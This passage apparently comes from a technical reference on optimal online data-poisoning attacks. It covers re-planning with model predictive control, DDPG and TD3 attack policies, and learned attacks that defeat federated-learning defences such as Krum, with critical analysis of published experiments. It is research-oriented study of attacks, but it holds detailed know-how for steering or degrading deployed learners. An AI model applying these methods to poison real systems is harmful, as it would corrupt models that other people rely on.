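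This only works for errors that vary from one plan to the next. If every plan is too short, or assumes the wrong update rule, every first step is wrong in a similar way. The attacker can still respond to the effects of these errors by re-planning, but each new plan has the same flaw.

### When planning for the average future is exact

In the table, the attacker who assumes that future items will be average does as well as any attacker without foresight can. This is an example of certainty equivalence, the principle that for a linear system with quadratic costs and independent noise, a controller can replace every future disturbance with its average and still choose the best action.

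For the running mean, write w_t for the difference between the clean item and its average. The displacement then follows

x_{t+1} = (1 − η)x_t + η(u_t + w_t)

Consider a future step, and let m be the displacement that the attacker expects after it. The actual displacement is m + ηw, where w has mean 0 and variance σ². Its expected squared distance from the target is

E[(m + ηw − 1)²] = (m − 1)² + η²σ²

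The scatter adds η²σ² to the objective whatever the attacker does, so it doesn't change which action is best. The value at each step, computed backwards from the end of the plan, is still a quadratic function of the displacement, so averaging over the scatter again adds only a constant and leaves the best action unchanged.

The attacker must still react to the real items as they arrive. Under certainty equivalence, re-planning for the average future at each step gives the best policy. Carrying out the first plan unchanged is worse, as the difference between 2.0 and 3.4 in the table shows.

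In other problems, the scatter may add more to the expected cost under some actions than others. In the example where the attacker chose between substituting an item today and waiting, tomorrow's two possible items averaged 0. Planning for that average puts the cost of waiting at 1, but the true expected cost is 2. The extra cost applies only if the attacker waits, so it affects the decision.

The nonlinear update of logistic regression causes a different problem. Suppose a feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability whatever the label, so it is useless for prediction. The attacker has pushed its weight from 0 to 1 and wants to keep it there. The feature's average value is 0, and an item with x = 0 doesn't change the weight. An attacker who plans for average items therefore expects the weight to stay at 1 without further interference.

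With η = 0.01, a real item whose feature agrees with its label raises the weight by about 0.003, while one that disagrees lowers it by about 0.007, because the model gets that item wrong. The weight therefore falls by an average of about 0.002 per step, and after 300 clean items it is down to about half. Re-planning limits the fall, because the attacker sees the weight dropping and pushes it back up, but each new plan still overestimates how long the push will last. Sampled futures would include both kinds of item, so the attacker could predict the fall. For nonlinear learners, this is a good reason to sample past items instead of averaging them.

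The loss from certainty-equivalent planning depends on the amount of noise. Messerer and colleagues prove that in smooth problems without constraints, over a fixed number of steps, the error in the action grows with the square of the noise level and the loss grows with its fourth power. Halving a small noise level therefore cuts the loss by a factor of about 16. In the logistic example, if the useless feature took the values +0.1 and −0.1, the fall the attacker fails to predict would be roughly a hundred times slower.

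The theorem may not apply near constraints. In a numerical example, Messerer and colleagues penalised a system for falling below a limit. For some starting points, the fourth-power pattern stopped holding at a noise level of about 0.1, roughly when the limit began to matter. Poisoning problems often have such limits. For example, pixel values have a fixed range, and the learner that Wang and Chaudhuri studied pulls outlying items back into a bounded region.

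### Solving the optimisation problem

If each item has d features that the attacker can change, the plan has h × d unknowns. To save running time, Zhang and colleagues reduced the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST from 784 features to 30, which cut an 80-step plan from 62,720 unknowns to 2,400.

The attacker can set up the problem in two ways. One is to substitute the update rule into itself, so that the poisoned items are the only unknowns. The attacker's objective at the last step then depends on every earlier item through a long chain of updates. The other is to treat the learner's future parameters as unknowns too, and impose the update rule as a set of constraints. This makes the problem larger, but each constraint connects only two neighbouring steps, which solvers can exploit. Zhang and colleagues use this second form. For k-means with two cluster centres and 30 features, each step adds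 60 learner parameters and the 30 values of a poisoned item, so an 80-step plan has 7,200 unknowns. For a neural network with a million parameters, a plan of the same length would have more than 80 million.

Zhang and colleagues use IPOPT, a general-purpose solver for nonlinear problems with constraints. This interior-point method uses derivatives to choose each step and approaches any limits on the unknowns from the inside. They describe it as suitable for "modest-sized" problems, and the attacker must solve a new problem for every item in the stream.

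Linear problems are much easier. In a 2010 email that Skogestad and Adams reproduce, Cutler describes a controller for an ammonia plant that adjusts 41 variables to control 160 others. It re-plans every ten seconds, and each plan takes less than half a second.

Nonlinear solvers have also become faster. Each new plan has the same structure as the last, with different numbers for the current state and the sampled items. In *GPU-Accelerated Direct Transcription-Based Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Gondosiswanto and Pulsipher (2026) compute once whatever depends only on this structure, reuse it in every later plan, and run the calculations on a graphics processor. In simulations of a distillation column and a heated plate, this cut total running times by more than a factor of ten. A poisoning attack has the same repeated structure, so it could probably benefit too, though each plan would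 still take more computation for a learner with many more parameters.

An attacker who changes labels has a harder problem, because each label must be either +1 or −1 and a solver can't use derivatives to improve it gradually. With one label per step, a 20-step plan has about a million possible label combinations and an 80-step plan has about 10^24. This is a mixed-integer nonlinear problem, in which some unknowns are continuous and others can take only discrete values. Solvers for such problems typically start by allowing intermediate values, then use the results to rule out large groups of combinations without checking each one. Zhang and colleagues suggest the commercial solver KNITRO, but their experiments changed only features.

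### A second case: steering a forecaster

The same approach can work against a model that has finished learning. In *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, Chen and Zhu (2019) attack an autoregressive forecaster, which predicts the next value of a series from a weighted sum of recent ones. The attacker changes the quantity the forecaster observes, and each change affects later values as well as the forecasts. The forecaster's weights stay fixed, so this isn't data poisoning in the strict sense, but the attacker again has to act in sequence without knowing the future noise.

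When the series follows a linear rule, Chen and Zhu use the linear-quadratic regulator, which works backwards through a Riccati equation, as in the running-mean example, and needs no re-planning. For a nonlinear rule, they use MPC and replace all future noise with its average, zero. To compute each plan, they approximate the system with a linear one around the current draft of the plan, solve that easier problem exactly, adjust the draft and repeat.

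In one linear test, the attacker did far worse with a greedy attack than with no attack. Over 50 trials, the quantity the attacker tries to minimize averaged 133.9 with no attack, 11.5 with the linear-quadratic attack and 1,492 with the greedy one. The forecaster gave a weight of 0.41 to the latest value, −0.29 to the one before and −0.68 to the one before that. The greedy attacker changed the latest value to correct the next forecast, but two steps later that value had a weight of larger magnitude and threw the forecast off by more. Each correction therefore required a bigger one later. With these weights, the series grows by about 20% per step under the greedy attack.

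Planning ahead made much less difference in a nonlinear test based on the growth of the US economy. The average cost, in units of 0.0001, was 6.87 with no attack, 3.23 with the greedy attack and 3.03 with five-step MPC.

In another test, the attacker knew neither the system nor the forecaster. It observed for the first 17 steps, then planned its attack using simple linear models that it refitted to recent data at every step. Its average cost was 4.20, compared with 1.43 for an attacker who knew both models and also waited 17 steps. Most of the difference came from a chaotic period soon after the attack began. In the trial that Chen and Zhu plot, the forecasts were close to the target after about step 25.

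## How is an attack policy learned before the attack begins?

Re-planning repeats much of the same work for every item. The attacker can instead do most of this work before the attack by training an attack policy φ, which turns the learner's parameters and the current clean item into a poisoned item. During the attack, the attacker only has to evaluate φ once per item.

### Training on simulated streams

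To train φ, the attacker needs some pre-attack data and a way to simulate the learner. Each simulated stream starts with the learner at θ_0. At each step, the attacker draws an item at random from the pre-attack data, uses φ to replace it, updates the simulated learner and records the running cost. After several hundred steps, the attacker scores φ by the discounted sum of these costs. With γ = 0.99, the first 500 steps carry more than 99% of the total discount weight. The attacker then adjusts φ to lower the score and simulates more streams.

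In the running-mean example with η = 0.01 and λ = 10, the best policy is simple. If x is the displacement of the learner's estimate and w is the difference between the current clean item and the mean, the attacker should add

u = 2.48 − 1.98x − 0.02w

An attacker could find these three numbers without the Riccati equation, by repeatedly changing one slightly and keeping the change if the simulated cost fell.

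This would be very slow for a neural network with 100,000 weights. A single score for 500 perturbations also doesn't show which of them helped. Reinforcement learning algorithms deal with this by estimating the long-term effect of each action separately.

### The actor and the critic

Zhang and colleagues use deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) developed in *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* for tasks such as controlling simulated robots. DDPG suits poisoning because it can handle continuous actions. Earlier deep reinforcement learning methods compared a short list of possible actions, but an item with 30 features would have about 2 × 10^14 possible versions even if each feature could take only three values.

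DDPG trains two neural networks. The actor is the policy φ, with weights w. The critic, Q(s, a), estimates the total discounted cost if the attacker sends item a in state s and follows the actor from then on. This Q is unrelated to the coefficients Q_k in the Riccati equation. Lillicrap and colleagues maximise rewards, whereas the attacker minimises costs, so the signs below are the opposite of theirs.

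The running mean shows what the critic contributes. Suppose that the actor starts by never interfering, which has a total cost of 1000. If the attacker adds u to the first item only, an exact critic gives

Q = 1000 − 10.05u + 1.03u²

The minimum is at u = 4.9. The attacker can do the same calculation for every displacement and make the results the new policy. This new policy needs a new critic, because the old one assumed that all interference would stop after the current item. Repeating the process gives:

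| Round | Perturbation of the first item | Total discounted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start (no attack) | 0 | 1000 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 538 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 380 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 371 |

After three rounds, the policy's score matches that of the best possible policy when both are rounded to the nearest whole number. This method is called policy iteration. DDPG approximates it with an inexact critic and many small updates to both the actor and critic networks.

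The critic learns from individual steps. Each simulated step gives a transition, which consists of the state s, the item a, the running cost g and the next state s′. From these the attacker computes a target

y = g + γQ′(s′, φ′(s′))

and adjusts the critic to reduce the average of (Q(s, a) − y)². This is a temporal-difference update, in which the estimate for one state moves towards the observed cost plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The critic therefore doesn't have to wait for the end of a stream, but accurate estimates can take a long time to spread. Suppose it puts the cost of never interfering at 900 when the true figure is 1000. The new target is 10 + 0.99 × 900 = 901, so even a perfect fit to this target removes only 1% of the error. Halving the error takes about 69 such rounds.

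The actor then changes according to the policy gradient formula:

∇_w J ≈ average over s of [∇_a Q(s, a) at a = φ(s)] × ∇_w φ(s)

Here J is the expected total cost. The factor in brackets is how the total cost would change if the attacker altered the item slightly, and the last factor is how the actor's weights affect the item. The attacker moves the weights against the gradient to reduce J. In the running-mean example, the factor in brackets starts at about −10, which is 50 times the greedy attacker's −0.2.

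Q′ and φ′ in the target are slowly changing copies of the two networks. In Lillicrap and colleagues' settings, each update moves them 0.1% of the way towards the current networks. Without these copies, the critic would be fitted to targets that shift whenever it changes, and its errors could grow. The attacker also stores up to a million transitions in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, because consecutive transitions are too similar. Old transitions remain useful after the actor has changed, since the target uses the current policy's choice for the next step.

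None of this guarantees that training will converge, and Lillicrap and colleagues list the large number of training episodes as DDPG's main limitation.

### Exploration against a slow learner

If the actor always sends the same item in a given state, training produces no data on whether another item would be better. DDPG therefore adds random noise to the actor's choices during training. Lillicrap and colleagues used noise that changes gradually from step to step, because in systems with momentum, independent pushes in random directions tend to cancel out.

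A slow learner causes a similar problem, because the attacker tries many different items but sees the learner in only a narrow range of states. In the running-mean example, if the attacker adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every item, the learner's estimate varies by only about 0.07. With noise that keeps 85% of its value from one step to the next, roughly as in Lillicrap and colleagues' settings, the estimate varies by about 0.24. Starting the simulated learner from many different values of θ would be a more direct remedy.

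Other researchers have found independent noise sufficient. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, saw no benefit from correlated noise in their robot simulations. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) applies DDPG to an underwater vehicle that follows pipelines and also uses independent noise.

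### What TD3 changes

The actor is trained to choose items to which the critic assigns a low cost. Some of these are good choices, but others look good only because the critic underestimates their cost. Suppose ten possible items all have a true cost of 100, and the critic's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 85. This error then enters the targets for earlier states and spreads. Fujimoto and colleagues show that DDPG has this bias, which is an overestimate when the critic estimates rewards instead of costs.

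Their algorithm, twin delayed DDPG (TD3), makes three changes:

- It trains two critics and uses the more pessimistic estimate in the target. In the example, if the second critic's errors were independent of the first's, the average estimate would be slightly above 100. In practice the two critics share training data and targets, so their errors are partly the same.
- It updates the actor only once for every two updates of the critics, so that the critics have time to become more accurate.
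- It adds a little noise to the next action when it computes the target. An item then gets a low estimated cost only if similar items do too, which makes it harder for the actor to exploit a narrow error in the critic.

The second critic seems to matter most. Removing it cut the score by 44% to 80% on three of four simulated robots but made no real difference on the fourth. Later work on learned poisoning attacks has mostly used TD3.

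### A large cost once, then a small one per item

Zhang and colleagues' policy took 24 hours to train on a desktop processor. Once trained, such a policy takes very little computation to use, whereas a re-planning attacker has to solve a new optimisation problem for each item. The networks of Lillicrap and colleagues have about 130,000 weights, so choosing an item takes roughly 130,000 multiplications, which any modern computer can do in a fraction of a second.

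Learning in advance therefore suits long streams, where the computation used for training is spread over many items, and fast ones, where a solver couldn't finish in time. Re-planning is more flexible because the attacker can change the target model or λ between items, whereas a trained policy is tied to the target and λ used in training unless the attacker made them part of its input.

### What a frozen policy misses

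Zhang and colleagues trained their policy once, on a surrogate distribution built from 1,000 pre-attack items, and kept it fixed during the attack to test how well it would generalise.

A frozen policy still responds to events because its inputs include the learner's current parameters and the current item. If the learner drifts back towards the clean data, the policy makes larger changes. But the attacker does not update its initial estimate of future items.

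Freezing the policy does the attacker little harm when the stream's distribution doesn't change. With 1,000 items that have a standard deviation of 1, the attacker's estimate of the mean has a typical error of 0.032. Another 300 items, the length of Zhang and colleagues' attacks on real data, would reduce the error only to 0.028. The clean items in their experiments always came from the same distribution, which favoured a frozen policy.

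Suppose the clean items in the running-mean example average 0 during training and −1 during the attack, while the target stays at 1. The frozen policy holds the learner's estimate at about 0.50, with a running cost of 4.7 per step. A policy retrained on the new data would hold it at 0.67, with a cost of 3.9. Without an attack the cost would be 40, so the frozen policy still achieves most of the possible reduction. A neural network might do worse than this linear rule, because the shift could take the learner into states it never reached in training, where the network's output can be arbitrary.

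Periodic retraining would update the attacker's estimate of the stream and let the policy train on the states that the learner reaches. The attacker could start from the existing networks, which should take less time than training new ones. But the more often the attacker retrains, the more computation happens during the attack, as it does with re-planning.

Retraining the attack policy would also help if the defender changed the update rule. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (2024) calls an attack adaptive if it can adjust to both the training process and the defence. A frozen policy responds to the training process, but it responds to the defence only through the defence's effects on the learner's parameters.

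### Does "model-free" mean "black-box"?

Zhang and colleagues describe DDPG as model-free and conclude that it also works in a black-box setting, where the attacker doesn't know the update rule f. Margiotta and colleagues claim more cautiously that reinforcement learning suits "grey box" settings.

DDPG is model-free in the technical sense. An MPC solver needs a formula for f and usually its derivatives, whereas DDPG learns only from examples of what happened after each action and gets the derivative in its policy gradient from the critic.

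But in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, these examples came from a simulation that contained f, so the experiments did not test a black-box attack. Realistically, an attacker who doesn't know the formula could produce the same examples by running a copy of the learner without seeing its code. An attacker with no copy would have to learn from the real system.

Training the policy on the real learner would take far too long in most cases. Lillicrap and colleagues trained for up to 2.5 million steps on each task, and Margiotta and colleagues used training episodes of 40,000 updates each. If a learner updates once a day, one of those episodes would last about 110 years. For a model that updates every five hours, as Cursor's can, 2.5 million steps would take about 1,400 years. The attacker also couldn't reset the real learner to its starting point, and clumsy, exploratory poisoning might well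 attract attention.

A trained policy also has to observe the learner. Both Zhang and colleagues and Margiotta and colleagues give their policies the learner's parameters as input. An attacker who sees only the learner's answers doesn't have those parameters, but might instead use its answers to a fixed set of test questions, along with a record of past items. Lillicrap and colleagues note that when an agent can't observe the full state, it may need the whole history of observations and actions. A policy that works from these inputs would be closer to a true black-box attack, but would probably need even more training.

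### From tens of inputs to millions

Even an attacker who can see every parameter may have too many to use. The number of inputs to the policy is the number of learner parameters plus the size of the current item:

| Learner | Parameters | Inputs to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 4 features | 4 | 9 |
| Logistic regression, 30 features | 30 | 61 |
| k-means, 2 centres and 30 features | 60 | 90 |
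| Two-layer network, 10 inputs and 100 hidden units | 1,100 | 1,110 |
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | about 11 million | over 11 million |

The first three learners come from Zhang and colleagues' experiments, and the fourth comes from Margiotta and colleagues. The first three are similar in size to the robot tasks for which Lillicrap and colleagues designed DDPG, where the policy had at most about 100 inputs.

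For ResNet-18, an actor with 400 units in its first layer, as in Lillicrap and colleagues' networks, would need more than 4 billion weights in that layer alone. A replay buffer of a million states would take up about 44 terabytes. DDPG has worked with tens of thousands of inputs when they were the pixels of an image, but there the network could use the relationships between neighbouring pixels, and a list of model parameters has no such simple layout.

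Margiotta and colleagues call reinforcement learning attacks impractical for large architectures for this reason. Even for their two-layer network, they give the policy only the 100 weights of the final layer. This greatly reduces the number of inputs but leaves out part of the state. Two learners with the same final layer and different earlier layers can respond differently to the same poisoned item, and the policy can't distinguish them.

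### A learned attack on federated learning

The best-documented learned attack on larger models is in *Learning to Attack Federated Learning* (Li, Sun and Zheng, 2022). In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the devices, each of them returns a gradient (a proposed change to the model) computed from its own data, and the server combines the gradients.

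In Li and colleagues' main experiments, the attacker controls 20 of 100 devices and the server picks 10 at random for each round, so about one round in ten includes no malicious device. The attacker tries to make the model as inaccurate as possible by having the malicious devices send false gradients, which gives it more freedom than altering data would. The control problem is otherwise much like the one in online data poisoning, but here the unknown is the honest devices' future gradients.

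Li and colleagues argue that earlier researchers on learned attacks, including Zhang and colleagues, assumed an accurate simulator and unlimited training time. They also reject purely model-free learning because it would need too many rounds of real interaction. Their attacker starts with no data except 200 images held by the malicious devices, and must build a simulator during the real training.

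For the first 100 rounds, the malicious devices do no harm. They use the changes in the shared model to reconstruct approximate examples of the honest devices' data, then add these to their own images. The simulator draws data from this collection to imitate the honest devices. It also imitates the server, since the attacker is assumed to know the learning rate, the number of devices and the rule for combining gradients. Li and colleagues assume that a real round takes 72 seconds, mostly spent waiting for devices to respond, whereas a simulated round takes about 0.05 seconds. The attacker can therefore train a TD3 policy on 40,000 to 80,000 simulated rounds within eight hours, while the real training runs for 20 hours. The attack starts after round 100 with the policy learned so far, which keeps improving until round 400.

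For all but the smallest networks, the policy takes as input only the parameters of the last hidden layer and the number of malicious devices selected in that round. It outputs two or three numbers that control a separate search for a harmful gradient, for example by setting how many steps the search takes and how large the final gradient is. Reinforcement learning therefore tunes a hand-designed attack rather than inventing one. The search also removes much of the speed advantage of a trained policy. Against one defence, each attack on a model of handwritten digits took 5.8 seconds, compared with 0.25 and 7.7 seconds for two hand-designed attacks.

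The learned attack did much more damage than the hand-designed ones. Against Krum, a defence that discards gradients unlike the others, it quickly cut accuracy on handwritten digits to about 10%, no better than guessing. Against a stronger defence, which limits the size of each gradient and then takes the median for every parameter, it cut accuracy to about 50% on average. The hand-designed attacks could also cause a sharp drop when a round included many malicious devices, but accuracy then recovered quickly, whereas the learned attack kept it low. The learned attack did this without seeing the honest devices' gradients, which two of the hand-designed attacks were allowed to use.

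Li and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to long-term planning. This is plausible, but their comparison doesn't separate the effect of planning from that of tuning. They also tuned the learned policy in simulation against the particular defence, while one of the main attacks they compared it with used a fixed strength. A one-step attack tuned in the same simulator would have been a fairer test of whether planning ahead matters.

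With only 7 malicious devices out of 100, neither the learned attack nor the hand-designed ones did significant damage, though with 8 the learned attack was still very effective. It also had little effect on a server that checked gradients against a small, representative set of trusted data, unless the attacker had access to that set. Training was unstable, so a longer run did not always give a better policy. Li and colleagues suggest choosing the best policy in a separate test environment, which again requires a simulator.

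An accurate simulator helped, but a rough one was often enough. When the attacker skipped reconstructing images and used only its own 200, the model's accuracy under attack rose from below 10% to at most 20%. For ResNet-18, reconstruction took too long, so Li and colleagues trained the policy on 500 of the attacker's own images, which took about 20 hours. Against Krum, the attack still reduced accuracy to 9.5% on a task with ten classes.

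Simplifying the policy makes learned attacks possible on large models, but it can also remove most of their advantage, as a test on a network with only 28 parameters shows. Against the median defence, the best hand-designed attack left the final model 89.0% accurate, and a learned policy with two outputs lowered that only to 88.0%. A policy that chose all 28 numbers of the false gradient lowered it to 68.9%. Accuracy fell to the same figure under two other defences, which suggests that the final model was giving every input the same answer. Against the defence with trusted data, the two-output policy had no effect, while the 28-output policy again reduced accuracy to 68.9%.

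### Later work

*Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2023) extends the approach to backdoors. The attacker again trains a far-sighted policy in a simulator, but this time builds the simulator from its own data and common knowledge of the system.

Li and colleagues also proposed combining their attack with meta-learning, which trains a policy to adapt quickly to new tasks. They hoped this would let one policy attack different training tasks and would lead to black-box attacks. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) develop such an attack in *A Meta-Reinforcement Learning-Based Poisoning Attack Framework Against Federated Learning*.

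Defenders can also learn a policy in advance. *Meta Stackelberg Game* trains the server's defence policy against simulated attacks. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem if the attacker's behaviour is fixed, but if the attacker can adapt, the defender has to train against an opponent whose best attack depends on the defence.

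## How did the three attacks compare on the same streams, and at what computing cost?

Zhang and colleagues ran the greedy attack, re-planning and a learned DDPG policy against the same learners, first on an artificial stream and then on ten streams built from real datasets. They compared these with no attack and with the clairvoyant attack. Re-planning and the DDPG policy came close to the clairvoyant attack on most streams, while the greedy attack did barely better than no attack.

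### Pushing two clusters apart

In the artificial test, each item is a single number from one of two bell curves, which have means of −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner runs soft k-means with two centres. Each item pulls both centres towards it, but the nearer one moves much more, by up to 1% of the distance (η = 0.01). The centres start at −2 and +2, so clean data draw them inwards. The attacker wants them to move outwards instead, to −3 and +3. As in the running-mean example, λ is 10 and γ is 0.99. Every attack faced the same stream of 500 items, with these results:

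| Attack | Total discounted cost | Share of the clairvoyant attacker's saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,643 | 0% |
| Greedy | 3,372 | 11% |
| Re-planning | 1,265 | 99.6% |
| Learned policy (DDPG) | 1,267 | 99.5% |
| Clairvoyant | 1,256 | 100% |

The greedy attack made small changes, which failed to push the centres towards the targets. The re-planning attack made large changes early on, which moved the centres quickly, and then smaller ones that held them near the targets. The learned policy behaved in much the same way as re-planning.

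A simplified version of the test gives a rough idea of the size of these changes. Suppose each centre receives half of the items, its clean items average exactly −1 or +1, and their scatter can be ignored. Each centre then moves an average of 0.5% of the way towards its items per step, and the method used for the running mean gives the best attack. By this reference's calculation, the total cost is about 3,620 with no attack, 3,370 with the greedy attack and 1,260 with the best plan. The match with the published figures is partly luck, since the scatter in a single stream can shift the no-attack figure by a few percent.

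In this simplified test, the far-sighted attacker moves the first item by about 3.9, almost four standard deviations. Its loss on that step is 34, compared with 20 for doing nothing. The changes then shrink to about 1.7, which is enough to hold the centres near −2.7 and +2.7. The greedy attacker never moves an item by more than about 0.2, and the centres drift back to about −1.2 and +1.2.

For the re-planning horizon in this test, the paper gives h = 100 in the text but h = 80 in the figure legend. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, because in the simplified test the choice between them changes the total cost by less than 1%.

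### Ten streams from real data

For the other tests, Zhang and colleagues used five datasets with online logistic regression and five with k-means. If a dataset had more than 30 features, they reduced them to 30 with principal component analysis (PCA), which combines the original features into a smaller set that keeps as much of the variation as possible. They then rescaled every feature to mean 0 and variance 1, and produced each stream by drawing records at random with replacement.

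Each test lasted 300 steps, again with η = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. The re-planning and DDPG attackers both started with 1,000 pre-attack items. The learner's starting parameters and the attacker's target were random.

For k-means, the attacker's objective was the same as in the artificial test. For logistic regression, the nefarious cost was minus the cosine of the angle between θ and the target θ†, with λ = 100. This cost does not depend on the length of θ, which has no effect on the label the model predicts. The running cost can therefore be negative, as low as −100 per step.

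The table lists the tasks and the horizon the re-planning attacker used. As in the form of the planning problem described earlier, the unknowns are the poisoned features and the learner's future parameters.

| Learner | Dataset | Features used | Learner parameters | Unknowns in an 80-step plan | Horizon used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Banknote Authentication | 4 | 4 | 640 | 80 |
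| Logistic regression | Breast Cancer | 9 | 9 | 1,440 | 80 |
| Logistic regression | Cardiotocography | 25 | 25 | 4,000 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | Sonar | 30 of 60 | 30 | 4,800 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | 30 of 784 | 30 | 4,800 | 20 |
| k-means, 2 centres | User Knowledge | 6 | 12 | 1,440 | 80 |
| k-means, 2 centres | Breast Cancer | 10 | 20 | 2,400 | 80 |
| k-means, 3 centres | Seeds | 8 | 24 | 2,560 | 80 |
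| k-means, 5 centres | Posture | 11 | 55 | 5,280 | 80 |
| k-means, 2 centres | MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | 30 of 784 | 60 | 7,200 | 80 |

Re-planning did as well as the clairvoyant attack on all seven tasks with an 80-step horizon, and DDPG did nearly as well on most of them. On the three tasks with a 20-step horizon, DDPG did better than re-planning. The greedy attack did only slightly better than no attack on all ten tasks.

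Zhang and colleagues attribute DDPG's three wins to the short, 20-step planning horizon on those tasks, which is very plausible for such slow learners. But these were also the logistic regression tasks with the most features, and the paper gives no results for longer plans on them or for 20-step plans on the other seven tasks. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the horizon from that of the task.

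### How much one run per task can show

Each curve in the paper appears to come from a single stream. Zhang and colleagues define the cost they plot as the cost on one realisation of the data, and mention no repeated runs or error bars. They chose the starting model and target at random to demonstrate robustness, but seem to have drawn them only once for each dataset.

One stream is enough to show that planning ahead helps. In the running-mean example, if the clean items have a standard deviation of 1, the best attack reduces the cost by an average of 629, with a standard deviation across streams of only about 50. The greedy attack's poor result on all ten real datasets is also unlikely to be chance. But one stream isn't enough to tell whether re-planning or DDPG is better when their costs differ by 2 out of more than 1,200.

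All the learners had at most 60 parameters and a learning rate of 0.01. Greedy attacks do worst against learners that update this slowly, as the running-mean example showed. The greedy attacker also used the same weight λ as the other attackers, although a one-step attack needs a larger one to make up for the later effects it ignores. The tests therefore show that this greedy attack is weak, but not that every one-step attack is.

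The streams made forecasting easy because items came independently from a fixed dataset and the attacker had already seen 1,000 of them. Sonar has only 208 records, so 1,000 random draws would include about 99% of them. The attacker didn't know the order of future items but had already seen nearly all the items that could arrive.

The attacker also saw the learner's exact parameters, could change every item by any amount, and faced no defence. These conditions probably favoured the far-sighted attacks most, because a filter for unusual items would be most likely to catch their large early changes and might miss the greedy attack's small ones.

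On the two MNIST tasks and Sonar, the attacker changed the 30 features produced by PCA instead of the original measurements. After rescaling, a change of a given size carries the same penalty in every feature, even though some features account for much more of the variation in the original data than others. The penalty is therefore a poor measure of how visible a change would be in an image, and some changes might correspond to impossible pixel values.

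Zhang and colleagues measured success by the attacker's objective function and don't report how many of the learner's predictions were wrong. The attacks could have caused many errors, because with 30 features a random target is usually almost at right angles to a good classifier, and a model that reached it would often do little better than guessing.

### An equal computing budget

According to the 2019 version of the paper, training the DDPG policy took 24 hours on an Intel Core i7-6800K, which it describes as having 12 cores. TechSpot's *Intel Core i7-6800K* lists 6 cores that can run 12 threads and a release date of May 2016, so this was an ordinary desktop processor even in 2019.

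Zhang and colleagues chose each re-planning horizon so that all 300 plans together would take no longer than DDPG's 24 hours of training. The re-planning attacker could therefore spend up to 288 seconds, on average, on each poisoned item. This makes the comparison fairer than one that ignores computing time, but the result depends on the length of the stream. With 3,000 items, the same 24 hours would leave only 29 seconds per plan, which would probably require shorter horizons.

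The budget also includes only one training run. Reinforcement learning often takes several runs to find good settings, and any extra runs would add to DDPG's total. Re-planning has fewer settings to tune, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as the more stable method.

The real-data tests used only horizons of 20 and 80 steps. On the three harder tasks, the re-planning attacker might also have been able to plan 30 or 40 steps ahead within the budget, which might have narrowed the gap with DDPG.

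The number of unknowns alone doesn't explain why those tasks were harder. An 80-step plan for cardiotocography has 4,000 unknowns and was apparently too slow, while one for k-means on MNIST has 7,200 and was not. The paper doesn't discuss this difference, but it is possibly because logistic regression is harder for a solver, as in the earlier example of a local optimum.

### When to use which attack

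Zhang and colleagues recommend re-planning for problems of moderate size when the learner updates infrequently, for example once a day. They recommend DDPG for large problems when the learner updates too often to allow new computation at every step.

The advice about update frequency is sound, and for slow learners the case for re-planning is stronger than the equal-time tests suggest. If a learner updates once a day, the attacker has 86,400 seconds for each plan, 300 times as much as in the tests. If computing time grows in proportion to the horizon, an 80-step plan on the three harder tasks would take up to about 20 minutes, well within the time available. The rule of equal total computing time led to the short horizons that let DDPG win, but a real attacker on a daily stream wouldn't have to follow it. Even a model that updates every five hours, as Cursor's can, would leave more than 60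 times as long as the tests allowed, though a model of that size is far beyond either method as tested.

The advice about problem size has less support, because learned policies also become impractical for large models unless they leave out most of the parameters.

Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) write in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* that, for control problems in general, engineers tend to use MPC when data are scarce and they have a model that suits an optimiser, and reinforcement learning when they can generate plenty of training data. The attacker in these tests knew the update rule f, and so could both plan with a model and simulate as many training streams as necessary. The choice between MPC and reinforcement learning therefore came down mainly to computing time.

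### What faster computers and solvers would change

Both methods are now much faster than they were in 2019. For planning, the most useful comparison comes from Gondosiswanto and Pulsipher, because their baseline uses IPOPT, the same solver that Zhang and colleagues used. Their distillation column has 32 trays and a plan of 90 time steps, which gives more than 5,000 unknowns, about as many as the larger poisoning plans. They measured the total time for a complete simulation under several set-ups:

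| Set-up | Distillation column | Heated plate |
|---|---|---|
| IPOPT on an ordinary processor, starting afresh each time | 58.7 s | 125.4 s |
| The same, reusing the problem's structure and the last solution | 19.1 s | 77.3 s |
| A faster modelling tool, with the same reuse | 8.8 s | 36.5 s |
| A graphics processor and a different solver, with the same reuse | 3.0 s | 3.3 s |

The setup in the last row is about 20 times faster than the one in the first for the column and 38 times faster for the plate. If an attacker achieved the same speed-up, a plan that took 288 seconds would take between 8 and 15 seconds. Much of the gain doesn't require a graphics processor. Solvers designed for control problems can also save time on ordinary processors. *Differentiable Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Frey, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2025) reports a solver more than three times as fast as two leading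 alternatives on problems that also require the solution's derivatives.

Even the slowest set-up in the table needed only 0.4 seconds per plan for the column and 3.3 for the plate. The poisoning problems may be harder to solve, and the hardware was older, but a gap this large suggests that a more efficient program could have planned much further ahead in the same time. The 288 seconds is therefore a limit on the attacker's computing time, and a good implementation may need far less.

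Reusing the last solution might help an attacker less than it helps an engineer. Gondosiswanto and Pulsipher found that it helped less after a large change in the target temperature, and an attacker who samples a new future for every plan changes the problem each time. The attacker could keep the old sample and move it forward by one step. This would make the last solution a better starting point, but sampling errors would then persist from one plan to the next instead of averaging out.

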